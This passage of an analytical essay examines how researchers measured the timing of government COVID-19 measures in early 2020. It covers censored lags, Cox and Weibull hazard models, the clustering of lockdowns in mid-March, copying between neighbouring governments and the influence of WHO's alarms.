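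Some governments never reached the threshold, so they have no true waiting time to include in an average. Ma and colleagues report that the United States and Sweden stayed below 80, but they don't explain how their averages treat such countries. The problem also affects the average for the six countries or regions that acted first. Their highest scores averaged only 74.6, so at least one of them never passed 80.

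Leaving out governments that hadn't acted by the end of a study makes responses look faster than they were. Suppose four governments act after 5, 10, 15 and 20 days, and a fifth still hasn't acted when the study ends on day 60. Without the fifth, the average wait is 12.5 days. If the researcher counts its wait as 60 days, the average is 22, which is still too low because its actual wait was longer. The median of all five waits is 15 days however long the fifth government takes, so the median is often a better summary than the average.

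Summan and Nandi's analysis of delay leaves out governments that took longer than 30 or 45 days, depending on the model. Their separate analysis of whether each government acted within the limit includes the slow ones, but treats a wait of 2 days the same as a wait of 29. A study that drops both the earliest and the slowest governments will make response times look more similar than they were.

### Time-to-event models

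Statisticians call an incomplete waiting time censored. If a government hadn't acted by day 60, its wait is censored at 60 days, meaning that it lasted longer than 60 days but its exact length is unknown. Time-to-event models can use this partial information. Medical researchers developed many of these models to study survival, since some patients are still alive when a trial ends.

The models work with the hazard, which is the chance that a government acts on a given day if it has not acted already. Suppose the hazard is 5% every day. The chance that the government is still waiting after one day is 0.95, after two days 0.95 × 0.95, and after t days 0.95 to the power t. The median wait is the time at which this chance falls to one half:

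t = ln(0.5) / ln(0.95) ≈ 13.5 days

With a hazard of 10%, the median wait is about 6.6 days. After 30 days, 21% of governments with the lower hazard would still be waiting, compared with 4% of those with the higher one.

The five governments above show how the method uses a censored wait. If the hazard is constant, its best estimate is the number of governments that acted divided by the total days that all five governments waited. Four governments acted during 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 60 = 110 days of waiting, so the estimate is 3.6% a day. Leaving out the fifth government gives 4 / 50, or 8% a day, which is more than twice as high.

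Real hazards were not constant. Almost no government closed its schools in January 2020, and a large share did so in the middle of March. The Cox model, named after the statistician David Cox, allows for this:

h(t) = h0(t) exp(βX)

Here, h(t) is a country's hazard on day t, and X is a characteristic of the country, such as its income. The baseline hazard, h0(t), is the hazard for a country with X = 0, and it can change over time in any way. The coefficient β measures how X changes the hazard. To estimate β, a researcher compares each government that acts with all the governments still waiting on that day. If those that act tend to have higher values of X, β is positive. Because each comparison is between governments on the same day, the researcher doesn't need to know the shape of h0(t).

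The hazard ratio is exp(β), the factor by which the hazard changes when X rises by one unit. If β is 0.69, the hazard ratio is 2, and a country that hasn't yet acted is twice as likely to act on any given day if it has one more unit of X. A rise of two units multiplies the hazard by four. A ratio below 1 means a slower response. In *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave*, the hazard ratio for closing primary schools was 0.25 for countries with a high gross domestic product (GDP). Among countries whose primary schools were still open, those with a high GDP were about a quarter as likely to close them at any given time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.51, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth to a half.

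A hazard ratio of 0.25 translates into a wait four times as long only if the hazard is constant. When nearly all governments act within a few weeks, even a large difference in hazard may amount to a few days.

Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues' results make it possible to calculate the difference. They used a Weibull model, which has the same form as the Cox model but assumes that the baseline hazard follows the curve ρt^(ρ−1). The hazard rises with time if ρ is above 1, and they estimated ρ at 11.48 for school closures, a very steep rise. Countries whose health systems scored one standard deviation higher on epidemic preparedness had a hazard ratio of 0.64, which the article describes as a 36% delay. But in a Weibull model, a hazard ratio of r multiplies the waiting time by r^(−1/ρ), which here is 1.04, so the wait was about 4% longer. Since the average closure came 77 days after 31 December, the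 better-prepared countries closed their schools about three days later.

Assuming a particular curve can also produce misleading figures. The same study calculates that countries were 42 times as likely to close their schools ten days after WHO's declaration as seven days after it. But the earliest national closure in its data came 20 days after the declaration, so the figure describes the fitted curve before any country had closed its schools.

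Siedschlag and Yan adapted the method to daily records. Their model gives the probability p that a waiting government acts on day t:

p = 1 − exp(−exp(βX(t) + γZ + α(t)))

X(t) stands for conditions that change from day to day, such as the number of cases, and Z for fixed characteristics, such as the share of older people. The term α(t) serves as the baseline hazard. The exponential of a coefficient is still a hazard ratio.

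In their basic form, all of these models assume that a hazard ratio stays constant over time, which is doubtful for early 2020. For example, experience of an earlier epidemic might have made a government much more likely to act in January but hardly more likely in late March, when nearly every government was acting. A single hazard ratio would average these two effects.

The models can handle governments that never acted, but they can't by themselves handle negative lags, which occur when a government acted before its first case. One solution is to start every country's clock on the same early date and include the first case as a variable that changes from 0 to 1 when it happens. This keeps governments with negative lags in the analysis.

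Comparing results from several start events is a useful check only if the gaps between those events vary by country. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues obtained the same hazard ratio for preparedness, 0.64, whether they counted from 31 December or from WHO's declaration. This was almost certain, because moving a common start date by a month shortens every country's lag equally. They also obtained 0.64 when counting from the first case, which is more informative because its date varies by country. Earlier detection in well-prepared countries is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason they seemed slower to close their schools.

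### The trouble with case counts

Because a government with 5,000 cases has more reason to act than one with 5, the model could include the current number of cases, so that it compares only governments facing similar outbreaks. But the number of cases on a given day depends partly on what the government has already done.

Suppose two countries have equally close travel links to China. One restricts flights and traces contacts in early February, and has 20 cases by mid-March. The other does neither, has 2,000 cases by mid-March, and locks down a week before the first. A model of the time to lockdown would correctly show that more cases went with faster action. But it would not account for the measures that kept the first country's cases low, and might even classify its government as the slower responder.

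Siedschlag and Yan tried to reduce this problem by averaging cases over the previous seven days. Restrictions take time to affect confirmed cases, so one that begins today can't have changed that average, but a travel ban from a month before could have. They acknowledge that earlier restrictions influence later ones through the number of cases, and argue that this makes them unlikely to distort the results. That is reasonable for studying how governments reacted to the cases they saw. But holding cases constant can hide part of a characteristic's effect on how soon governments acted overall, because the characteristic may have worked by keeping cases low.

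Redlin (2022), in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19*, faced the same two-way relationship when studying how strict governments were between January 2020 and October 2021. One of the remedies was instrumental variables, which are meant to isolate changes in case numbers that the policy didn't cause. The estimated effect of cases on strictness barely changed. This is mildly reassuring, but the instruments came from the same data rather than an outside source of variation, and these estimates concern how strict governments were, not how soon they acted.

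The testing problem also affects case counts. A country with good laboratories finds more of its infections, so holding the count constant may mean comparing a small, well-tested outbreak with a large, poorly tested one. It is safer to report results both with and without current cases, and to rely more on characteristics measured before the pandemic.

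## How long governments took

Ma and colleagues followed 148 countries from 1 January to 1 May 2020 and measured how long each took to go from its first reported case to a Stringency Index above 80, which roughly corresponds to a lockdown. The median was 20 days. A quarter of countries took 12 days or less, and a quarter took 33 days or more. The mean was higher, at 26 days, because a few countries took much longer than the rest.

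They also sorted the countries by the date of each government's first measure of any kind, meaning the first day its index rose above zero:

| First measure | Countries | Median days from first case to an index above 80 | Median days from first measure to an index above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 January | 6 | 48.5 | 92 |
| 13 January to 12 February | 74 | 25 | 57.5 |
| 13 February to 11 March | 45 | 17 | 22.5 |
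| After 11 March | 23 | 9.5 | 13 |

Governments that started late appear to have been about five times as fast as those that started early, but most of that difference comes from when the clock starts. Some of these figures should also be read with caution for another reason.

### The countries missing from the median

Ma and colleagues don't explain how they treated countries that never passed 80, but they probably left them out of the medians. They report a median lag of 22.5 days for the 45 countries that first acted between 13 February and 11 March. Lags are whole numbers of days, and the median of 45 whole numbers is also a whole number, so at least one country must be missing from the calculation.

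The figures for the six earliest governments are the least reliable. Their reported mean lag from first case is 48.1 days, but six or fewer whole numbers can't average 48.1 (for six, a total of 288 days gives 48.0, and 289 gives 48.2).

If the calculation does leave out governments that never passed 80, the median of 20 days covers only those that did. If a third of all countries never passed it, the median for all countries would be the upper quartile of the remaining two-thirds, which is 33 days.

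A third is a plausible share. Cross and colleagues used data from July 2020 to list the highest score of each OECD member and China, and at least 15 of these 38 countries stayed below 80. But Britain, one of the 15, passed 80 in the earlier data that Ma and colleagues used, so fewer countries may be missing from their median.

The study's end date also limits how long a measured lag could be. A government that first acted on 2 January had 120 days to pass 80 before the data stopped, and one that first acted on 12 March had 50, so very long lags could appear only among governments that started early.

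Studies that measured the time to a different event found similar gaps. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* (Medline, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) found that 41 countries took between 5 and 59 days from their first case to a nationwide stay-at-home order, with a mean of 25.2. It included only countries that issued such an order, and many did not. In *YouTubing at Home* (2021), which also used OxCGRT data, 41 countries, a third of the sample, had no stay-at-home requirement on any of about 200 days.

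Medline and colleagues found almost the same range among 43 American states, from 7 to 62 days, with a mean of 24.0. So lags can differ by almost eight weeks even between places that share a national government and most of their news.

Governments were much quicker to take milder steps. Siedschlag and Yan found that most of their 124 countries had introduced some domestic restriction by the time of their first death, and some had done so before their first case. Among governments that had not yet acted when they found a case, about 6% acted on any given day, or an average wait of about 17 days. Countries most commonly reached their strictest response 30 to 40 days after the first case, or 20 to 30 days after the first death.

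### One fortnight in March

Governments' response times look different when compared by calendar date instead of by days since each country's first case. Hale and colleagues plotted when each of 183 governments reached 50 on their containment and health index, which adds policies such as testing and contact tracing to the closures in the Stringency Index. Nearly all of the governments reached 50 within about the same two weeks in mid-March.

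Governments made the jump at similar times even though their outbreaks were at different stages. The dates of countries' tenth deaths were far more spread out than the dates of the policies. Most governments made the jump before their country's tenth death, and many before its tenth recorded case. Countries also introduced measures in a similar order. Within 20 days of its first measure, a typical country had introduced public information campaigns, travel controls and testing, while economic support usually came later.

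A score of 50 on this index is a much lower threshold than 80 on the Stringency Index, and some governments that reached it early were slow to go further. The National counted 396 deaths in Britain and 1,433 in Iran before their lockdowns. By contrast, *Changes in mobility patterns in Europe during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) lists Denmark, Iceland, Norway and Poland among the countries that locked down before anyone there had died of the disease.

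Still, the same data that gave such different lags also show clustering at the higher bar, an index above 80. The date each group of governments passed 80 can be roughly estimated by starting from the middle of each period in Ma and colleagues' table and adding the median number of days from first measure to an index above 80. The estimates are rough because governments didn't start evenly throughout each period. Governments that began between 13 January and 12 February passed 80 around 25 March, those that began in the following four weeks around 20 March, and those that began after 11 March around 30 March. The six earliest, whose figures are doubtful, passed it around 8 April. The estimated dates for passing 80 are therefore less than three weeks apart, although the starting dates are more than two months apart.

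Cross and colleagues' figures for the OECD and China show the same convergence. The median country took its first measure on 31 January and reached its highest Stringency Index score at the end of March. The middle half of countries took their first measures over a span of about 34 days, but reached their highest scores within 16 days of one another, roughly from 23 March to 8 April.

By 4 February, 25 of the 38 governments had taken their first measure, often no more than screening travellers or informing the public. The other 13 took theirs between 24 February and 14 March, after the outbreak in northern Italy had surfaced. No government took its first measure in the 19 days after 4 February, a gap that corresponds to the "lost month" the Independent Panel described.

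### Arrival dates and action dates

These two pictures are compatible because a lag is a difference between two dates. Let A be the date of a country's first confirmed case and D the date its government acted, both counted from the start of the year. The lag is L = D − A, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) across countries is:

Var(L) = Var(D) + Var(A) − 2Cov(D, A)

The covariance, Cov(D, A), measures how much the two dates vary together. If every government acted exactly 30 days after its first case, Var(D), Var(A) and Cov(D, A) would all be equal, and Var(L) would be zero. If governments ignored the date of their own first case, the covariance would be about zero, and all the variation in arrival dates would be added to the variation in lags.

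National school closures were closer to the second situation. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues found a standard deviation of 18 days for the dates of first cases and 7 days for the dates of closures. If every government had closed its schools on the same day, the lags between the two would still have had a standard deviation of 18 days.

Arrival dates varied a great deal even within Europe. *First cases of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the WHO European Region* (Spiteri, Fielding and colleagues, 2020) lists nine countries with confirmed cases by 21 February. Eight of them were among the 31 countries in a group made up of Britain, the European Union and the wider European Economic Area. The other 23 found their first cases within about the next three weeks, since *Rapidly increasing cumulative incidence of coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* reports cases in all 31 by 15 March.

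Cross and colleagues' country figures are detailed enough to calculate all the terms of the formula, with D as the date of each country's highest Stringency Index. Some countries have to come out first. China's first case was identified only in hindsight. The figures for Iceland and Latvia imply first cases before 21 February, when neither was on Spiteri and colleagues' list, and those for Hungary imply a first case on 31 March, two weeks after every EU country had one. Chile was still tightening its rules in July, long after the first wave of lockdowns. For the remaining 33 OECD countries, in squared days:

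376 = 102 + 307 − 2 × 16.5

The dates on which countries found their first case had a variance of 307, three times that of the dates on which their governments reached their strictest point. The lag between the two dates had a standard deviation of 19.4 days. If all 33 governments had reached their strictest point on the same date, the standard deviation would still have been 17.5 days. If they had all found their first case on the same date but reached their strictest point when they actually did, it would have been 10.1 days.

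The covariance is also very small. A country whose first case came 30 days later reached its strictest point only about a day and a half later, so its lag was about four weeks shorter. This is why the governments in the last row of Ma and colleagues' table appear to have responded so quickly. They first acted after 11 March and were mostly in East and West Africa, where the virus was found late, but they tightened their rules at about the same time as everyone else.

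France and Slovenia illustrate the effect. France reported its first three cases, the first in Europe, on 24 January. It locked down and reached its highest Stringency Index on 17 March, a lag of 53 days. Slovenia found its first case on 5 March and reached its highest index on 30 March, a lag of 25 days. The two maximums were almost identical, at 91 and 90. Slovenia reached its maximum 13 days after France, but its lag was less than half as long.

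This calculation uses variance, which is sensitive to extreme values. Adding Chile back raises the variance of the action dates from 102 to 361, which is more than the variance of the arrival dates. A also depends on testing and early travel restrictions, so some of the 307 may reflect policy.

The result also depends on which action counts as the response. If D is the date of the first measure, its standard deviation for the same 33 countries is 18.1 days, slightly more than that of the arrival dates. So these governments differed widely in when they first reacted, and much less in when they became strict. Even the smaller differences matter, because ten days is a long time when infections double every two or three days.

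### Eight countries, ranked twice

The table below uses a national stay-at-home order as the end event. A rank of 1 means fastest.

| Country | First confirmed case | National stay-at-home order | Lag in days | Rank by lag | Rank by date of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 28 February | 25 March | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Italy | 31 January | 10 March | 39 | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 31 January | 23 March | 52 | 3 | 3 |
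| France | 24 January | 17 March | 53 | 4 | 2 |
| Vietnam | 23 January | 1 April | 69 | 5 | 5 |
| Sweden | 1 February | None by 1 May | More than 90 | – | – |
| United States | 21 January | None by 1 May | More than 101 | – | – |
| Japan | 15 January | None by 1 May | More than 107 | – | – |

The Italian and French lockdown dates are from *COVID-19 timeline betrays European countries' different responses*. Vietnam's order is the prime minister's Directive 16. The first-case dates for the United Kingdom, Sweden, the United States and Japan are derived from Cross and colleagues' figures. Other databases can differ by a day, which is enough to affect a ranking. Delatorre and colleagues date Britain's first case to 30 January, which would put Britain level with France.

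New Zealand had the shortest lag but was the fourth of these countries to lock down. It locked down eight days after France, but its lag was half as long because its first case came five weeks later. The lag is better for comparing how long governments waited once the virus was known to be in their country, while the date of the order is better for comparing how slowly they acted on news available to everyone.

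Italy's position depends on which patient counts as its first. According to *No evidence of SARS-CoV-2 in hospitalized patients with severe acute respiratory syndrome*, doctors immediately isolated the two tourists recorded as cases on 31 January, who probably infected nobody. If the count starts instead on 21 February, when doctors in Codogno diagnosed the first patient known to have caught the virus in Italy, the lag is 18 days, shorter than New Zealand's.

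Counting from a country's hundredth case instead of its first reduces this problem. According to Brookings, the time between the two ranged from 7 days in Iran to 45 in India. It was 23 days in Italy and 36 in France. Italy locked down about 16 days after its hundredth case and France about 17, so the two-week gap between them when counting from the first case almost disappears. India issued its stay-at-home order on 24 March, nearly eight weeks after its first case but only about ten days after its hundredth.

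Italy's position changes again if the response is timed to the country's highest Stringency Index instead of to its lockdown. Italy was the first of these countries to lock down, but it kept adding restrictions and reached its highest index on about 12 April. Only three of the 38 countries in Cross and colleagues' data reached theirs later.

Vietnam is last of the five in both rankings, but it had kept its schools closed since early February. Measuring the lag to a stay-at-home order leaves out everything a government did earlier, including measures that may have made the order less urgent.

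### Governments that never reached the threshold

Japan, Sweden and the United States have censored lags, so the table gives only a minimum for each. If ranked, they would be joint last, because each had already waited longer than Vietnam did. Ranking them by their minimum lags would be a mistake, since Japan's minimum is longer than Sweden's only because Japan's first case came earlier.

Ranking these governments joint last is right for calculating the median, but it describes their responses poorly. Japan and Sweden never became strict, and their highest Stringency Index values were almost the same, at 47 and 46, but Japan started much earlier. It took its first measure on about 7 January, eight days before its first case, and only China acted earlier among the 38 countries. Sweden took its first measure 37 days after its first case, and only Estonia and Chile started later in the year.

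Sweden also decided against a lockdown, a choice that *Impact of national lockdown on COVID-19 deaths in select European countries* (2020) calls conscious. Deciding against a lockdown is different from being slow to impose one, so for Japan and Sweden it is more informative to report the time to the first measure and the highest level separately, and to list both countries as never having reached the stricter threshold.

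No single national date describes the United States' response, because stay-at-home orders came from the states. One state took 7 days and another took 62. The country's Stringency Index peaked at 73 on about 21 March, five days before New Zealand's peaked at 96. But the national score follows the strictest states, so that date can make the others look faster than they were.

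## International alarms and copying between governments

Most governments imposed strict measures in the same two weeks of March 2020, even though their outbreaks had begun weeks apart. They may have been responding to an alarm from WHO, copying each other, or reacting separately to the news from Italy. All three explanations predict roughly the same dates, so timing alone can't distinguish them.

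Individual measures were clustered as tightly as the index scores. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) found that four of the five measures it charted each reached about 80% of OECD countries within two weeks. Worldwide, 157 countries closed their schools within 56 days of the first country to do so, according to *Diffusion by Leadership* (Shen and Vega, 2025). For some measures, governments mostly either went straight to the strictest level or held back, according to *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (2023).

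### The legal alarm and the word "pandemic"

The formal alarm system is the International Health Regulations, legally binding rules that WHO's members rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. A government must assess unusual outbreaks on its territory and notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if one could become an international emergency. Because the deadline runs from the assessment, a notification can be on time even if it comes weeks after the outbreak began. WHO can also ask a country to verify press reports or tips from other governments, and the country then has 24 hours to give an initial reply. WHO cannot punish a government that doesn't comply.

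WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, after consulting the affected country and an emergency committee. After declaring one, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, but these are only advice. Governments may go further, although the regulations forbid them to restrict international travel if they have reasonable alternatives. Shen and Vega note that governments have often broken this rule.

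The declaration of 30 January 2020 was the strongest legal alarm WHO could raise. The Director-General called COVID-19 a pandemic 41 days later, on 11 March, but the word had no legal meaning in the regulations, so it gave governments no new duties and WHO no new powers.

### What the 2025 amendments changed

Since 19 September 2025, the regulations have included a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one when an infectious disease that already counts as an international emergency requires rapid international coordination and is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. If the category had existed in January 2020, the Director-General might have been able to use it before the virus had spread far.

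The recommendations that follow an alarm are still only advice. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, concluded that the amendments gave WHO no new powers. Many of the amendments concern access to vaccines, treatments and tests. Each country must also name an authority to coordinate its own compliance. A new committee of member states will discuss progress on implementation, but it can't enforce anything. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement, which Shen and Vega say also has no coercive mechanism.

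WHO members rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", which would have covered events that fall short of an emergency but still call for WHO's recommendations. Such an alert would have suited the situation on 23 January 2020, when the emergency committee was evenly split and the Director-General could only declare an emergency or declare nothing.

The new rules also don't apply in the eleven countries that rejected them, which include Brazil, Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States. Seven of these countries said they needed parliamentary approval first, so their rejections may be temporary. If WHO declares a pandemic emergency, it will be using an alert level that some large countries haven't accepted.

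### Copying in 36 countries

Sebhatu and colleagues tested whether governments followed their neighbours, using OxCGRT data on 36 OECD countries from 15 January to 30 March 2020. They used a Cox model to analyse the time from each country's first reported case until a measure applied nationwide. The model covered closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country and running public information campaigns. The data contain 138 adoptions of these measures.

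The variable of most interest was the number of countries in the same region that had already adopted the same measure. Four of the six regions were in Europe, one covered Asia and the Pacific, and one covered the Americas. Each further adoption in a region multiplied the hazard for the remaining governments by 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). The effects multiply, so three further adoptions imply a factor of 1.32³, or about 2.3, with an interval from about 1.5 to 3.6.

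For example, a government with a 5% chance of closing its schools on any given day has about a 30% chance of closing them within a week. If three of its neighbours close theirs, its daily chance is multiplied by 2.3 to 11.5%, and its chance of closing them within a week rises to about 57%.

A country's own death rate did not clearly predict how soon its government acted. The estimated hazard ratio for one more death per 100,000 people was 0.10, which would mean that governments with more deaths acted more slowly, but the estimate is imprecise and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.01 to about 1.4. Most of these governments acted before many people had died, so the data show little about how they would have responded to a high death rate. Using confirmed cases instead of deaths didn't change the main results.

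Population density was the strongest predictor, with denser countries acting sooner. Countries with more hospital beds acted later. More democratic countries were slower but followed their neighbours more closely. Other studies partly dispute this last finding.

Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that governments followed each other's lead, and that a shared threat is "at best, a partial answer". Their two main reasons are that regional adoptions predicted faster action for each measure separately, and that a count of adoptions across the whole OECD gave similar but weaker results. If governments had only reacted to the same global threat, there would be no obvious reason for nearby countries to matter more.

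### Neighbours share more than policies

Nearby countries might matter more because the threat was regional. Suppose five neighbouring governments each decide independently to close schools once deaths in their region pass a threshold. Their thresholds differ slightly, so they close schools on five successive days in March. In another region, where the epidemic is three weeks behind, no government closes its schools. A researcher would find that governments were more likely to act if several neighbours had already acted, even though none of them had copied another.

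The common-shock objection is that a rise in the number of governments in a region adopting a measure doesn't by itself show that they are copying each other, because they may all be responding to the same outbreak. In March 2020 travellers carried infections between neighbouring countries, whose newspapers showed the same pictures of Italian hospitals.

Controlling for deaths in each country helps only partly. Deaths lag infections, so two countries with the same number of deaths can have very different outbreaks. The control also leaves out deaths in neighboring countries, which a sensible government would have treated as a warning.

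The start event makes this worse, because the clock in Sebhatu and colleagues' model starts at each country's first case. The model therefore compares countries that are the same number of days past their first case, even when those days are weeks apart on the calendar. France was ten days past its first case on 3 February, when no European government had closed its schools nationwide. Slovenia was ten days past its first case on 15 March, when many had. Slovenia's government had more examples to copy, but it also knew far more about the virus. The model's estimate of neighbours' influence may therefore include the effect of the later date.

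Sebhatu and colleagues tried adding a variable for the period after WHO's statement of 11 March. The main results held, but the variable overlapped so much with the adoption counts that they left it out of the main model. It also changes only once, on 11 March, which makes it a crude measure of news that was getting worse every day. Measuring every country's response time from the same date would be a better test, because the model would then compare governments that had all seen the same day's news. This still wouldn't account for shocks that hit one region harder than another.

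Mistur, Givens and Matisoff (2020) provide better evidence of copying in *Contagious COVID-19 Policies*. Using daily data for 2020 from around the world and a method that removes stable differences between countries, they found that governments followed political peers and countries that shared their language, as well as geographic neighbours. Regional infection is a less convincing explanation for the language result, because countries can share a language without sharing a border. However, such countries may still share news and travellers, as Britain and Australia do.

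A government can also have a practical reason to follow its neighbours. Zhao, Holtz and Aral (2021) estimated in *Interdependent program evaluation* that trips from locked-down places to open ones within the United States rose by 12% to 29%. If the same happens between countries, a government whose neighbours lock down can expect more visitors, some of them infected, which gives it a reason to close its own shops and restaurants. The effect was probably smaller between countries that had closed their borders.

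### Tightening spread and relaxation did not

*Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) used daily data for OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022 and found that a country's Stringency Index tended to rise in the days after its neighbours became stricter. It found no detectable effect when neighbours relaxed their rules. This pattern was stronger in countries with weaker institutions. If neighbours had moved together only because infections rose and fell across a region, they should have loosened their rules together as well as tightening them together.

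Curini's *Policy emulation and government intervention*, a summary for the European Center for Austrian Economics Foundation (ECAEF), reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in the average stringency of neighbouring countries had roughly double the impact of a one-standard-deviation rise in the country's own deaths per million. Some of what looks like a response to neighbours' policies may be a response to infections that hadn't yet shown up in the death count, because deaths are a late and noisy sign of an outbreak, and a neighbour's restrictions also indicate how bad its government thinks the outbreak is.

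The asymmetry is a problem for the simplest version of the common-shock objection. It doesn't rule out the objection, because a new variant can frighten every government in a region on the same day, while evidence that an outbreak is fading builds up slowly. Governments can also reasonably disagree about when it's safe to reopen.

Practical spillovers can be asymmetric too. Zhao and colleagues found that when places reopened, travel from them to places still locked down fell by 6% to 7% between nearby counties and by 14% to 18% between distant ones. So a neighbour's lockdown can send visitors across the border and give a government reason to tighten, but a neighbour's reopening doesn't create matching pressure to relax. That would produce the pattern Curini and colleagues found even if governments weren't copying each other, although Curini and colleagues studied countries, while Zhao and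 colleagues studied one country with open internal borders.

Most of the days in Curini and colleagues' data also come after the first wave, so their results are better evidence about how restrictions changed over two years than about the fortnight in March. Governments had almost no restrictions to relax in that fortnight.

The finding that governments with weaker institutions copied more has at least two possible explanations. Curini's summary for ECAEF suggests that these governments looked abroad partly because they doubted they could cope if something went wrong. Its example is ski resorts in the winter of 2020–21, which Switzerland reopened and Italy kept closed. But a government with poor data on its own outbreak also has good reason to treat its neighbours' decisions as information, so copying more may be its best option.

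Curini also argues that governments probably erred towards too much restriction for too long. Diffusion data alone can't establish this, because whether a government copied its neighbour doesn't settle whether it was right to act. Judging that requires an estimate of what the restriction achieved. Sebhatu and colleagues are more careful, saying that their study can't determine the best timing for any country.

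### Learning, imitation and blame

If some governments did follow others, they may have had different reasons. Shen and Vega call it "learning" when a government adopts a policy because of its results elsewhere, and "imitation" when it adopts one quickly, knowing little more than that others have. A government may also follow others to avoid blame, since if things go badly, voters and journalists are more likely to punish a leader who acted differently from the rest.

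Governments had almost no time to learn from each other's results in mid-March. Italy's national lockdown was a week old on 16 March, and many of the people falling ill that week had caught the virus before the lockdown. By comparison, Shen and Vega mention a hospital financing reform that took 18 years to spread through the OECD as governments learned from each other. China's results were available earlier, but they don't explain very well why most governments acted when they did, because the joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts had described them more than two weeks before.

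By then, governments could learn from Italy how quickly an outbreak could fill hospitals, and that a European democracy could order its whole population to stay at home. They were learning about the threat and what was feasible, not whether the policy worked. That was a good reason to act, but their decisions would appear as copying in a count of earlier adoptions.

Researchers have used much the same count to measure different motives. *Policy diffusion theory, evidence-informed public health, and public health political science*, a review of 39 articles, includes a study that measured learning by the number of bordering governments that had adopted a policy. Sebhatu and colleagues use nearly the same measure as evidence of mimicry. The count is useful for predicting what a government will do, but it does not show why.

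According to Curini's summary, policies spread from the closest countries rather than the most successful ones. If governments had been learning from results, they should have followed the countries that had contained the virus best. The finding therefore counts against that kind of learning, at least over the two years as a whole, and is consistent with either imitation or blame avoidance.

Blame avoidance also predicts the asymmetry. Staying closed while neighbours open is easier to defend than staying open while they close, which will look negligent if people die. Sebhatu and colleagues quote the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who thought that governments took similar measures "under fear of being accused of negligence". This is plausible given the daily comparisons between countries in the press in 2020, but none of these studies measures fear of blame directly. Cabinet papers and testimony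 to inquiries would be better evidence of it than adoption dates.

Border closures are also better evidence of copying than school closures. *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that national pandemic plans already included school closures but not border closures. Two governments that closed their schools in the same week may have been following similar plans written years earlier. Simultaneous border closures are harder to explain that way, especially as WHO was advising against travel restrictions.

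### Did the statement of 11 March matter?

Shen and Vega argue that WHO prompted much of the March wave of government measures. They ran a separate Cox model for each of five measures, using data from 1 January 2020 onwards. For each country, they measured the time from when its region reached ten cases to when its national government adopted the measure. They tested whether adoption was faster in the five days beginning on 11 March.

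| Measure | WHO's advice, according to Shen and Vega | Faster adoption in the five days from 11 March | Faster adoption when more countries in the region had acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing schools | Recommended | Yes | Yes |
| Closing workplaces | Recommended | Yes | No clear effect |
| Cancelling public events | Recommended | Yes | No clear effect |
| Restricting domestic travel | Discouraged | No clear effect | Yes |
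| Banning international travel | Discouraged | No clear effect | Yes |

Within five days of the statement, 31 countries had closed their schools and 46 had cancelled public events. Countries tended to adopt each of the five measures sooner when more countries worldwide had already acted. The regional results partly conflict with those of Sebhatu and colleagues, who found a regional effect for workplaces and public events too. Their model had no separate worldwide count, so the regional count may have reflected some of the worldwide trend.

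Shen and Vega call WHO's influence "leadership", meaning that governments followed an organisation they trusted even though it couldn't force them to. They cite surveys in which 83% of political and other elites rated WHO positively.

The common-shock objection is even stronger here than it was for neighbours. Italy announced its national lockdown two days before the statement, so any effect of that news would fall in the same five days. Shen and Vega control for worldwide deaths, for each country's own cases and for the days after China and the United States adopted a measure, but not for the days after Italy did.

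The five-day window is also the same for every country. If all the clocks started on one date, every waiting government would have the same value for this variable on any given day, and a Cox model would have no differences to compare. The main model can estimate an effect only because clocks started on different dates in different regions. It therefore compares, for example, European governments in mid-March with governments elsewhere that had reached the same day on their own clocks at another time. The estimate will include the effect of anything else that made mid-March unusual in Europe. (Shen and Vega report that a common start date doesn't change their finding, but that version would have to assume how the hazard changes over time.) The same objection about Italy applies to Siedschlag and Yan's estimate of the statement's effect.

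The best part of Shen and Vega's design is that it compares different measures. If governments were only panicking about Italy, one might expect travel restrictions to jump as well, but the models show no clear jump. This is some evidence that WHO's advice mattered, though the difference has other possible explanations. Many countries had already banned some international travel before 11 March, so fewer were left to do it. The news from Italy was also about a virus spreading inside a country, which is a better argument for closing schools than for closing borders. Finding a clear effect for one measure and an unclear effect for another also doesn't by itself establish that the two effects differ.

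WHO's advice was also less definite than the table suggests. The joint mission's report of 28 February told countries with outbreaks to prepare for stricter measures such as closing schools, through "multi-sector scenario planning and simulations", but did not tell them to adopt those measures. A document of 7 March contained similar recommendations.

However, WHO's statement of 11 March was an unusually blunt call for action, and at least one government probably used it to justify a decision it was already considering. A health minister who had been arguing for closures, for example, could now cite it. My best guess is that the statement brought some decisions forward by a few days, but these data can't separate its effect from that of events in Italy.

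Shen and Vega found little change in the adoption of these measures after WHO's January declaration, although it had legal force and the word "pandemic" did not. They conclude that a clear political message can move governments more than a legal instrument. But the elites who trusted WHO in March had presumably trusted it in January too, and the outbreak had grown in the meantime. Governments can act more easily on an alarm when the disease is visibly filling hospitals nearby than when it is still only a risk.

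Across the OECD countries and China, the median date of the first measure was the day after January's alarm, though most of these early steps were too mild to count among Shen and Vega's five measures. As in March, governments may have been responding to other events as well as the alarm, since Wuhan's lockdown and Europe's first cases came within about the same week.

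## Democracy, state capacity and health systems

Most studies of early 2020 have found that governments with skilled civil services and strong hospitals closed schools and ordered lockdowns later than others, although they might have been expected to respond first. Studies disagree about whether democracies responded faster or slower. Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as a response, which countries it covered and the date from which it measured delay.

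### Capable governments closed later

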